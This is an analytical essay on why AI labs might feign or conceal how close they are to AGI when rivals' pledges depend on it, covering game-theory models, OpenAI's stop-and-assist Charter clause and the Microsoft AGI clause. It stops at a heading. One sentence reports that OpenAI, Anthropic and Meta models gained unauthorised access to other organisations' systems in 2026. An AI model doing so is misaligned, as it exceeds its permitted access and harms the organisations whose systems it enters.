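# Incentives to feign or conceal proximity to AGI under conditional commitments

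## How a promise that depends on a rival's progress can reward a false report

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Some of the companies trying to build AGI have promised, or been urged to promise, that they will change course depending on how close another company has come to it. Such a promise is a *rival-conditioned pledge*. It may commit a company to stop, slow down, help the company in front, or keep a safeguard for as long as its rivals are well behind. An early example is the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first.

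A developer that slows down alone may lose the lead to someone less careful, so it prefers to pledge restraint that depends on what the others do. But if a rival will halt once it believes that a certain lab is close to AGI, the lab benefits from that belief whether or not it is true. A lab is *feigning proximity* when it makes others believe it is closer to AGI than it is, and *concealing proximity* when it makes them believe it is further away. Which of these helps the lab depends on how the others would respond.

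A lab may have a great deal to gain from a false report and still report honestly because it has scruples, fears exposure or does not care about the pledge. An incentive to mislead is therefore not evidence that a lab has misled anyone. Showing that it did requires knowing both what the lab believed and what it told others.

### The parts of a pledge

Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment describes a simpler, related promise, the if-then commitment. If an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model until they are ready. The capability that triggers this duty is called the "tripwire". In the primer's main example, it is the ability to coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The company that must act is also the best informed, because it can test its own model for this ability.

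A rival-conditioned pledge usually splits those roles. Suppose Lab A promises to halt its largest training run if Lab B comes close to AGI. Lab A is the *pledger*, the developer that made the promise and must act on it. Lab B is the *reporting lab*, the developer whose progress determines whether A must act. The *trigger* is B coming close to AGI, and the *response* is A's halt. The *evidence* consists of B's announcements, products and test scores, and whatever its former employees are willing to tell. A cannot observe the trigger directly, so it has to act on this evidence, much of which B controls.

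Sometimes the company that made the promise also has a motive to misreport. Under a *lead-conditioned pause*, a company promises to pause only while it is well ahead of its rivals. Its own estimate of its lead determines whether it has to stop, which gives it a reason to understate that lead.

The Carnegie Endowment primer proposes a buffer, so that the duty begins when tests suggest that the tripwire is near, before the capability is clearly present. This guards against acting too late, but it also lets someone who wants to trigger the pledge do so with weaker evidence. The worked example below quantifies this effect.

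### Which false belief pays

| If others believe that the lab is close, they will... | The lab gains by... |
|---|---|
| stop competing with it and help it | feigning proximity |
| halt or slow their own work | feigning proximity |
| inspect it | concealing proximity |
| restrict what it may build or sell | concealing proximity |
| speed up to catch it | concealing proximity |

A lab can face several of these incentives at once. A rival may have pledged to halt if the lab gets close to AGI, while a regulator is ready to restrict the lab for the same reason. The lab would then want the rival to believe it is close and the regulator to believe it is not. A public statement reaches both, so the lab has to weigh the benefit of the halt against the burden of the restriction, or make its claims only in private meetings.

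The pledger, like the reporting lab, can have a stake in how close the rival appears to be to AGI. A pledger that would rather not act gains if everyone thinks the rival is still far off, because the trigger then appears unmet. It can get this benefit without making a false statement, by setting a high standard of proof for the rival's progress or by not looking very hard.

### When claims are free

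Economists use the term *cheap talk* for a statement that is free to make and that nobody can check. Such a statement can still be informative if the speaker has no reason to lie. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates this with a firm, Rayco, that wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs. One job suits someone of high ability and the other someone of low ability, and only Sally knows which she is. If the wrong job would hurt her as well as Rayco, because she would be bored in the easy one or overwhelmed in the hard one, she has no reason to lie and Rayco can simply ask her.

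Now suppose the only change is that the demanding job pays better, so Sally wants it whatever her ability. She claims high ability whether or not she has it, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim. A lab facing a pledge to help the leader is in much the same position, because it wants the help whether it is close to AGI or nowhere near. *Lecture 4: Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT course slides (Wolitzky, 2024), lists the case where the sender always wants the receiver to act as one in which no equilibrium conveys any information.

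Two parties' interests often agree only in part. The classic treatment of this case is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which a sender who knows some quantity sends a message about it to a receiver, whose decision then affects both. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender reports only a range in which the quantity lies, never the exact figure, and that communication is more informative when the two parties' preferences are closer.

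A small calculation with the standard version of the model, which Wolitzky sets out, shows where the ranges come from. Let a lab's closeness to AGI lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, and suppose that the lab would like the pledger's estimate to be 0.1 above the truth. Exact reports cannot survive, because every lab would add 0.1 and the pledger would subtract it again. Two coarse messages can: "far" from labs below 0.3 and "near" from the rest. The pledger's best estimate is 0.15 after "far" and 0.65 after "near". A lab at exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, and both messages miss that by 0.25, so it is indifferent. Any lab lower down finds "near" too large an exaggeration to be attractive. If the lab's preferred overstatement grows to 0.25 or more, no such division works and talk conveys nothing at all. (Crawford and Sobel's original proof that these equilibria exist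 contained some incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, supplied a correct proof, and the theorem stands.)

Partial honesty is possible here because exaggerating too much hurts the exaggerator. This might also be true under a pledge with a graded response, for instance if a lab that seemed slightly closer to AGI got some help and one that seemed much closer got inspectors as well. It is not true when the pledge has a single on-off response that every lab wants.

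Wolitzky notes that a sender with a known motive to overstate its position seems able to admit credibly to being in the lowest one, since no sender in a better position would want to be mistaken for it. By the same logic, when a lab stands to gain from seeming close to AGI, its announcement that it is far behind deserves more belief than an announcement of a breakthrough.

In the laboratory experiments of *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, less information passed between players when their preferences diverged, as the theory predicts, and average payoffs were close to the predicted ones. But senders were consistently more truthful than the theory allows. Farrell and Rabin likewise remark that people seem to lie less, and question each other less, than game theory suggests. I would not rely heavily on these observations for companies, which have lawyers, investors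 and fortunes at stake, but they are still a reason not to conclude that someone is lying just because they have a motive to.

### A worked example of bluffing

In a hypothetical example, outsiders think there is a 0.3 chance that a lab is close to AGI. A pledger has promised to halt once it puts that chance at 0.5 or more. The lab wants the pledger to halt, whether or not the lab is close.

If a lab loses nothing by claiming to be close to AGI, it will make the claim whether or not it is close. A pledger who understands this will still put the probability that the lab is close at 0.3, below the threshold, after hearing the claim. The pledge therefore fails even when the lab is close, which is the situation it was made for. The possibility of bluffing causes this failure even if no lab fools anyone.

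Suppose instead that something holds distant labs back, so that they bluff only a share *x* of the time. Close labs always claim. By Bayes' rule, the pledger's belief after hearing a claim is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*).

If labs that are not close to AGI never bluff, the pledger's belief that a lab claiming to be close is telling the truth is 1. If they bluff with probability *x* = 0.2, that belief is about 0.68. It falls to exactly 0.5 at *x* = 3/7, or about 43 percent, and the pledge no longer applies if *x* is any higher. At that limit, the pledger halts in 60 percent of all cases, and in half of those the lab is not close.

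The more certain the pledger must be before it halts, the less bluffing the pledge can tolerate. If it waits until it is 90 percent sure that a rival is close to AGI, claims stop triggering the pledge once distant labs bluff more than about 5 percent of the time. If it adopts a buffer and acts at 40 percent, claims still trigger the pledge until distant labs bluff more than about 64 percent of the time. A cautious pledger therefore has to choose between halting unnecessarily fairly often and ignoring a claim that may be true.

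What could hold a distant lab back is the risk of exposure. Let *G* be what the lab gains from a successful bluff, *q* the chance that somebody detects the bluff before it pays off, and *K* the penalty on detection. Bluffing pays when

(1 − *q*)*G* > *qK*.

With *G* = 10, a detection chance of 0.5 calls for a penalty of at least 10, and a detection chance of 0.2 calls for at least 40. The formula assumes that a lab loses its gain on exposure. That is generous, since a rival that has already stood still for six months cannot get those months back. If the lab keeps the gain in any case, bluffing pays when *G* > *qK*, and the penalty has to be larger:

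| Chance of detection | Smallest deterrent penalty if exposure cancels the gain | Smallest deterrent penalty if the lab keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 100 |

A company can lose only what it has, which limits how large a penalty can be. If the largest possible penalty equals the gain from a false report, the chance of detection must be at least one half to deter the report, even in the milder case. For a prize as large as AGI, the limit on penalties could easily be the main constraint on deterrence.

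The check can also harm honest labs. Suppose it wrongly labels a lab that is truly close to AGI as a bluffer with probability *f*. That lab will report its progress only if (1 − *f*)*G* exceeds *fK*, so with a penalty of 40 the error rate must stay below 0.2. Raising the penalty to make up for poor detection therefore deters some of the labs that the pledger most needs to hear from. The model in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) falls between claims that can be faked without penalty and evidence that cannot be faked, because lying is possible but penalized.

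### Evidence that a lab can withhold but not forge

Under *verifiable disclosure*, such as a model passing a supervised test, the lab can keep quiet but cannot make things up. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated the consequences with a seller of boxed apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, the buyer knows that the seller has counted them, and the seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller gives no number, the buyer should assume that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". For the same reason, if the seller says "at least six", the buyer should assume that there are exactly six. Each seller therefore does best by disclosing everything. This reasoning is called *unraveling*.

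*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and may report or hide each one. Whatever the data show, the salesman can reveal everything, so the report he chooses must leave the buyer with at least as good an opinion of the product as the full truth would. But a rational buyer's opinions are correct on average, so if they are never too low, they can never be too high either. They must therefore match the truth in every case, and the salesman gains nothing by hiding information.

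This helps a pledge that rewards proximity. In the example above, a lab that was close would demonstrate its capability, the pledger's belief that it was close would rise from 0.3 to 1, and the pledger would halt. A lab that only claimed to be close would reveal that it had nothing to demonstrate, so no penalty for false claims would be needed.

The result depends on conditions that a pledge may not meet. One is that the claim is specific enough to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify with a scale, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. "We are close to AGI" resembles the doctor's claim. It is also partly a forecast, so a lab could be right about it and still have no finished system to test.

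A lab may also avoid showing its model to outsiders because doing so could give away methods to the rivals it wants to halt. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), in a summary of this literature, notes that when disclosure is costly, senders below some threshold keep quiet. A lab can then cite security as its reason for showing nothing, and outsiders cannot tell whether that reason is genuine.

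Most pledges either fire or do not, which also leaves room for vagueness. Grossman's apple seller gains from each extra apple he can prove, because the buyer pays more for it, but a lab gains nothing from further proof once the pledge has fired. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) points out that full disclosure can fail for this reason whenever the receiver has only a few possible actions. Suppose there are three equally likely grades of evidence, which put the chance that a lab is close at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and a pledge that fires at 0.5. A lab with middling evidence would not trigger the pledge if it showed its exact grade. But if the middle and top labs both prove only that they are "at least middling", the pledger's belief is 0.6 and it halts for both. The top lab has no reason to object, and the middle lab gets a halt that its own evidence does not justify, although neither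 has said anything false.

### Why concealing should be harder to expose

Unraveling also depends on Milgrom's assumption that the buyer can verify statements such as "I have reported everything I know," as well as the product data. He suggested relaxing this assumption by making the number of data uncertain, but left that to others. For AI labs, the equivalent statement is "this is our strongest model," which is much harder to verify than a test score.

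In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) examined the related question of why managers withhold forecasts whose release would move the share price without harming the business. Later work cites him for the explanation that investors are unsure whether the manager has a forecast at all. As *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) summarises it, a manager with bad evidence can withhold it and pass for one with no evidence. Investors therefore can't conclude from silence that the manager has the worst possible news.

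A numerical version, again illustrative, shows how little doubt it takes. Let a firm's value lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, and let *p* be the chance that the manager has no information. An informed manager stays silent whenever the true value is below the value *t* that investors infer from silence. That value solves

*t* = (*p*/2 + (1 − *p*)*t*²/2) / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*t*).

If *p* is zero, *t* is zero and every manager discloses, as in Grossman's model. If *p* is 0.5, managers hide every value below about 0.41. Even if *p* is 0.1, when investors are nearly certain that the manager knows something, managers hide every value below 0.24.

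The same argument applies to a lab that wants to seem distant, with a stronger model in place of the bad forecast. A lab with such a model in reserve stays silent about it, and a lab without one has nothing to show either, because it cannot prove that it has no such model. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a family of models in which unraveling fails because the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender cannot prove a lack of it. In one of these, which the paper credits to Wolinsky, the sender's evidence is a number, and the sender can disclose any number up to it. This fits AI testing closely, since a lab whose best model can do a hard task can always present one that does only easier tasks, but cannot present one that does harder tasks.

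It is easier to prove that a lab is close to AGI than to prove that it is not. Suppose the prior chance that a lab is close is 0.3. If the pledge rewards proximity, a demand for a demonstration can settle the matter. If being close brings restriction, the same demand leaves the chance at 0.3, because neither a close lab nor a distant one would give a demonstration. Outsiders would then have to search for a hidden model. Let *d* be the probability that a search finds a hidden model if there is one. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the lab is close falls to 0.3(1 − *d*) / (0.3(1 − *d*) + 0.7). A search that works half the time lowers it only to about 0.18, and getting it under 0.05 requires a search that works about 88 percent of the time. Under the penalty formula, if feigned claims are detected half the time and hidden models a fifth of the time, a gain of 10 requires a penalty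 of 10 for feigning and 40 for concealing.

The asymmetry is a prediction, and several things can weaken it. Demonstrations are less reliable than a scale reading. The Carnegie Endowment primer warns that a model may seem to have a capability when it has only memorised similar tasks, and Milgrom showed that when a buyer can take in only a few observations, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A sceptical assessor can allow for this selection only if they know roughly how many attempts the lab made. The primer also notes that a model that appears to lack a capability may show it with different prompts or better tools. A weak score may therefore come from a lab that held its model back or from testers who did not bring out its full ability.

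A more serious objection is that a lab can feign progress without faking a demonstration, by hinting at an unreleased model that outsiders cannot prove does not exist. Whether the hint works depends on who carries the burden of proof. The hint fails if the pledge takes effect only after a supervised test. But if reasonable suspicion is enough, or if the pledger accepts secrecy as a good excuse for not testing, feigning becomes about as hard to expose as concealing.

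Concealment is easier to expose when outsiders can tell whether there is anything to conceal. In a later model from Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. A powerful model needs chips, electricity and staff, so an inspector who could account for all of a lab's large training runs would have a good idea of whether an unseen model exists without testing it. The asymmetry is therefore strongest for outsiders who see only what a lab chooses to show them.

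The date of a test also matters, because the test measures a lab's progress only on the day it is run. In *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, senders with undated evidence may delay good evidence so that it appears fresh. A lab that wants to seem far from AGI could similarly release an old, weak result without a date and let readers assume it is current. Even an honest low score becomes less informative over the months, so a pledger who relies on it has to keep asking for new scores.

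Later behaviour can expose concealment. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, observe that managers sometimes break their silence after investors have learned bad news from another source, in order to show that the truth is less bad than feared. This reveals that they had the information all along. A lab that answered a leak about a secret model with detailed test results, to prove the model weaker than rumoured, would likewise reveal that it had already known what the model could do, and the dates on the results would show for how long.

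## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a rival

OpenAI made this promise in its 2018 Charter, a year before it launched a commercial subsidiary. It explained that it feared a race in the last stage of AGI development, with no time left for safety precautions. If "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements" but suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

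Standing aside fits the mission as the Charter defines it, because OpenAI would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others build AGI that benefits everyone. In 2023 OpenAI described the clause and its cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure that would give it the right incentives. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025 but kept the clause. It now has far more to lose by acting on the clause than it had in 2018, and it also decides whether it has to act.

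### What OpenAI would have to decide

The Charter does not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". AI researchers usually call a system aligned when it pursues the goals its developers intended, but here the word describes an organisation, presumably one that shares OpenAI's aim of benefiting all of humanity. It is also unclear whether the rival must meet a fixed standard of care or only be about as careful as OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and advocates that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in 2026, and OpenAI's case was arguably the most serious. OpenAI could cite such an incident to reject Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, under a fixed standard, but the same events might count in Anthropic's favour under a comparative one.

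The words "before we do" are ambiguous too. Suppose OpenAI comes close to AGI in January and a rival does so in March, but the rival is moving faster and will probably finish first. The clause applies if the words refer to who will finish first, but not if they refer to who came close first. OpenAI's stated worry about a late-stage race favours the first reading, since such a race is most intense when both labs are close. But the wording allows either, and under the second reading OpenAI could escape its obligation by announcing that it was already close. Feigning proximity would then be useful to the pledger as well as the rival. Not For Private Gain notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2026 that he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. There is no sign that he had the clause in mind, and a chief executive has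 plenty of other reasons to make such a forecast.

"Success" in the suggested trigger could mean that the rival builds AGI within two years, or that it does so before anyone else. Several labs can each have a better-than-even chance of building AGI by a given date, but at most one can have a better-than-even chance of being first. Let *p* be the chance that anyone builds AGI within two years, and *s* the chance that a particular rival is first if someone does. The stricter version requires

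*p* × *s* > 0.5.

If *p* is 0.7, the rival needs an *s* above about 0.71, which is a large lead. If the leader's *s* is only 0.4, the condition fails even when AGI is certain to arrive in time. Under the stricter version, the promise would therefore not take effect in a close race, which is the situation OpenAI said it was worried about. OpenAI also wrote only that this "might be" a typical condition, so it could choose another.

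The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, which lets OpenAI ask for proof before it helps anyone. The disadvantage is that very little happens automatically. The Charter doesn't specify whether assistance would mean staff, computing power, money or research, or whether OpenAI would have to stop competing before the rival had signed anything. Competition authorities would probably also want to examine a deal in which one leading AI company agreed to stop competing with another.

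Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI says that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have a real effect on how AGI turns out. This is compatible with the clause if OpenAI competes until a rival meets the condition and then stops. But it means that until then, OpenAI will be trying to make sure that no rival ever does. In 2018, OpenAI also expected to publish less of its research because of safety and security concerns. If other labs do the same, outsiders will have less evidence about who is close to AGI just as the question becomes urgent.

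### Who gains from which belief

A rival could gain a lot by feigning proximity to AGI. If OpenAI believed it, the rival could get OpenAI's help and no longer face competition from a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026. However, the clause is harder to exploit than the automatic halt in the earlier bluffing example, because OpenAI knows what progress at the frontier looks like and could refuse to sign anything until it had seen the rival's model pass a supervised test.

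The same test creates a problem for an honest rival. It might reveal methods to the competitor best placed to copy them, with no guarantee that OpenAI would then keep its word. Let *h* be the rival's estimate of the chance that OpenAI would honour the promise, *H* what the rival gains if it does, and *L* what the rival loses if OpenAI instead learns how far behind it is and speeds up. Coming forward pays only when

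*hH* > (1 − *h*)*L*.

If the possible gain and loss from disclosing its proximity to AGI are equal, the rival has reason to disclose only if it thinks OpenAI is more likely than not to comply. If the loss is three times the gain, it has to be more than 75 percent sure. A lab that doubts the promise therefore has reason to conceal its proximity. So does a lab that would like OpenAI to stop competing but does not want OpenAI's people involved in its work. Outsiders would find the concealment hard to expose, as with any hidden model.

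OpenAI's own motive to misjudge is probably the strongest, because it both applies the test and would bear the loss. Not For Private Gain values the OpenAI nonprofit's stake in the business at close to $200 billion, and OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Standing aside could destroy much of that value. The nonprofit is supposed to protect the mission, but it is also a large shareholder, and it will receive more shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain warns that this arrangement could lead the nonprofit to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the for-profit company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year after the restructuring.

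OpenAI could avoid acting on its promise without lying. Suppose a rival satisfies the clause, but OpenAI has to be persuaded that the rival is safety-conscious, close to AGI, and ahead of OpenAI, all of which are debatable. If honest but reluctant assessors accept each point 70 percent of the time, and their judgements are independent, the promise takes effect in only about 34 percent of the cases where it should.

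Some reasons for denying that the commitment applies are also harder to disprove than others. If OpenAI concludes that nobody is close and a rival builds AGI a year later, the conclusion looks bad, although a single outcome cannot prove that an estimate of, say, a 40 percent chance was dishonest. If OpenAI concludes that the rival is not careful enough, the rival's success does not refute it. But the easiest course is not to assess anyone. The Charter sets no schedule for reviewing rivals and doesn't name an assessor. A redrafted clause could add both.

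This motive would weaken, and might reverse, if OpenAI fell far behind. A lab with almost no chance of winning may prefer a partnership with the leader to an expensive defeat, and would then want the condition to be met. OpenAI's reluctance should be greatest when it still has a good chance of winning, which is also when its withdrawal would do most to slow a race.

Exposing a dishonest denial would require comparing OpenAI's public position with its internal forecasts, and litigation can sometimes reveal such material. In the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. A lawyer or regulator could ask whether OpenAI had ever assessed a rival under the clause, and what it had concluded. The answer would still be open to dispute if OpenAI had never written down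 an estimate.

### The argument that a rival had already met the condition

An argument published in March 2026 was based on Altman's published AGI timelines and a public ranking of AI models. According to the argument, if AGI was as near as Altman thought and safety-conscious rivals ranked above OpenAI, then a rival had come close to AGI first, and OpenAI should stop competing and help that rival.

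The argument is clever because one of its premises comes from OpenAI's own chief executive. It would be awkward for OpenAI to tell the public that AGI is near and then object that nobody can tell whether it is. The argument is weak where it infers a better-than-even chance from a high rank.

A ranking shows who is ahead, but not how far anyone is from AGI. Some model held first place even in years when hardly anyone expected AGI soon. The order also gives little indication of whether the lead is large or will last, and a public ranking leaves out any stronger models that labs have not released. Even under a very optimistic forecast, with a 90 percent chance that someone builds AGI within two years, the stricter version of the trigger would apply only if the leading rival had at least about a 56 percent chance of being first, given that someone succeeds, and first place in a ranking is not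 enough to establish that.

The argument is stronger if the trigger requires only that the rival build AGI within two years, whether or not it is first. If OpenAI's own chance of doing so is better than even, and a rival's models are about as good, it is hard to explain why the rival's chance should be much lower. This still leaves open which of them will get there first. Altman's optimism about OpenAI is evidence that some company is close to AGI, but it weakens the case that a rival will build it before OpenAI does.

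Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, regards leaderboards as an increasingly obsolete guide to progress and has published an internal measure of OpenAI's progress instead. There are good technical reasons for his view, but OpenAI also benefits when people stop relying on rankings that may favour its rivals. The internal measure cannot show how OpenAI compares with other labs, because comparable figures from them are not available.

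Altman's forecasts provide little evidence that AGI is close, because he has reason to sound optimistic whether or not it is. OpenAI raises money partly on the prospect of AGI, and it raised $122 billion in March 2026, the month the argument appeared. His forecast would carry more weight if it matched private planning documents, or if he had made it when doing so was against his interests.

OpenAI's 2023 statement described AGI more loosely than the Charter did, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, and Altman's August 2026 forecast concerned a system that he himself would call AGI. A prediction about one of these is not necessarily a prediction about the others. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft raised a related difficulty, because money under it depended on whether OpenAI itself had reached AGI.

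The Charter contains no rules of evidence, so it does not rule out using an investor forecast as evidence. The most reasonable use of such a forecast is to check whether OpenAI's statements are consistent. If OpenAI tells investors that AGI will probably arrive within two years, and admits that a careful rival is level with it or ahead, it ought to explain why the clause does not apply. The March argument is a good reason to ask for that explanation, but it does not show that a rival had met the condition.

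### What the attorneys general secured

Before the restructuring, the clause had some support in company law. The nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, a limited liability company. According to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* (2025), the company's operating agreement put its duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". When OpenAI proposed a new structure in December 2024, it did not mention the Charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, were then reviewing its plans. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) still cited the Charter as the source of its definition of AGI.

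OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring turned the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the PBC must publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists using those principles among the commitments. Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office as calling the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

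Commentators disagree about how much force this gives the clause. The page for 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* (2025), a podcast interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, describes it as still "binding". Whitmer also co-wrote Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement, which is more cautious. It notes that the commitment is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where it would need to be to bind the company legally.

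Each description has some merit. The attorneys general can sue if OpenAI breaks its agreements with them, which is stronger enforcement than most corporate statements of principle have. But the clearest duty in the California paragraph is to publish the Charter. OpenAI could keep the Charter online, never apply the clause, and argue that it had complied. In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain itself rated OpenAI compliant on this item because the Charter was still on the website. The attorney general could reply that OpenAI also said the PBC "will use" the principles, and that he relied on this when he agreed not to object.

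A dispute would go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The judge would have to decide what the paragraph requires and, if it requires OpenAI to use the clause, whether some rival had been close enough to AGI and careful enough. A rival seeking OpenAI's help could not easily sue, because it is not a party to the agreement.

The clause also has little protection against a rewrite. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of change, including changes to its statement of mission, and the nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to several major changes. Neither list includes amending the Charter. The memorandum refers to the Charter "as published" at a web address, without attaching a copy, so OpenAI and the attorney general could disagree about whether an edited version would satisfy the memorandum. Delaware must get advance notice of significant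 changes in corporate governance, which might include a change to the clause.

On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The stop-and-assist clause appears in the Charter under the heading "Long-term safety", so there is a good case that a decision to apply it is a safety issue. If the directors treated it as a commercial decision instead, they could lawfully consider the enormous financial cost of standing aside, which is the main motive for denying that the clause has been triggered. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not publicly explained what it thinks "safety and security" covers.

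### The newer principles and the position in December 2026

In April 2026 Altman published five new principles for OpenAI: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* compared them with the 2018 Charter and found that they do not mention stepping aside for a rival. OpenAI left the Charter up when it published the new list, so the commentary *Their principles* (2026) is premature in declaring the step-aside clause "gone".

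The nearest replacement for the promise appears under resilience. *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that OpenAI expects periods in which it will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before "proceeding further with our work". OpenAI would cooperate because a safety problem was unsolved, regardless of who was ahead, and would then continue its own work. A rival therefore could not remove OpenAI from the race by pretending to be close to AGI, and OpenAI would have no need to deny that a rival was ahead. But the statement is an expectation that does not specify what would trigger cooperation, and it does not commit OpenAI to helping a careful rival that is about to win.

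In June 2026, OpenAI said in its public policy agenda that five core principles guide its work, and linked to the new list (OpenAI, 2026). Under its agreement with California, however, the Charter describes the principles that the PBC will use. The lists overlap, and OpenAI may regard them as compatible, but they differ on what OpenAI should do if a safety-conscious rival is about to build AGI first.

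In September 2026, the coalition Not For Private Gain found the Charter still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact, but little public indication of how OpenAI now regards the obligation. OpenAI had not yet published the first annual mission report required by its restructuring agreements. The coalition asked OpenAI to say in that report whether it is still committed to the clause and to describe any preparations for carrying it out.

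OpenAI's more recent public arguments are hard to reconcile with leaving the race. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. If one leading lab withdrew and gave its resources to another, the recipient would become much more powerful, and OpenAI also promised in the Charter to avoid enabling undue concentrations of power. A board could sincerely refuse to assist a rival on those grounds, but a board that simply wanted to keep competing could give the same reason, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference.

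As of December 2026, OpenAI has neither revoked the clause nor publicly explained how it would carry it out. No rival is publicly known to have invoked it. There is also no public evidence that any lab has exaggerated its progress to trigger it, or that OpenAI concluded that a rival had met the condition and hid that conclusion. The lack of known bluffs is weak evidence of how labs would respond to a more dependable promise, because a rival that doubted OpenAI would stand aside had little reason to bluff.

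## The AGI clause in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019. Until April 2026, the contract between them contained an AGI clause, under which Microsoft would lose valuable rights once OpenAI reached AGI. Although this was an agreement between partners, it is relevant to pledges about rivals because it shows what companies do when money and rights depend on a declaration that AGI has arrived. While the clause lasted, OpenAI stood to gain if the declaration came early, and Microsoft if it came late. How much was at stake and who decided whether AGI had been reached changed from one version of the clause to the next.

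### From "pre-AGI technologies" to a profit test

In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. According to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract became public years later as an exhibit in the *Musk v. Altman* trial. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition of AGI, which is almost word for word the one in OpenAI's Charter.

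OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and it would also profit from the declaration. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* describes OpenAI's motive as regaining control of its technology and stifling competition, and Microsoft's as making that harder. Microsoft had a $13 billion investment to protect. California Insider reported from the trial that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave a target return of $92 billion on that investment, and that the target would grow by 20 percent a year from 2025 until OpenAI met the target.

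The definition of AGI was too vague to do much to stop OpenAI from making a self-serving declaration. OpenAI had a stronger reason to hold back because it still needed Microsoft's money and computers. Voiding its main backer's rights on a weak pretext would also have invited a lawsuit and frightened other investors. But a company has less reason to hold back as it finds other backers.

In 2023, the two companies reportedly adopted a much stricter test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Willison quotes a December 2024 report of this agreement by the news site The Information, based on documents that OpenAI gave investors.

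OpenAI still gained from declaring early, but a false declaration became harder to defend because Microsoft could compare it with OpenAI's accounts. However, the test reportedly required the *ability* to generate the profits, so OpenAI could have argued, before earning the money, that a new system would earn it. It is not publicly known whether the threshold rose with Microsoft's target return, but if it did, at 20 percent a year, it would have doubled in about four years.

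The profit test protected Microsoft by measuring profit rather than capability. A lab could pass it with a very successful product that was nowhere near AGI, or might never pass it despite building AGI, if it gave most of the benefits away. This may be tolerable in a commercial contract, but a safety pledge with the same trigger could fail to take effect even after a lab had built AGI, when the pledge was most needed.

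Windows Central mentions claims, made before the next renegotiation, that OpenAI planned to declare AGI prematurely by releasing an AI coding agent. OpenAI never did so, and the claims remain unproven. The contract gave OpenAI a motive to declare AGI early, as it would have given any company in its position.

### The expert panel of October 2025

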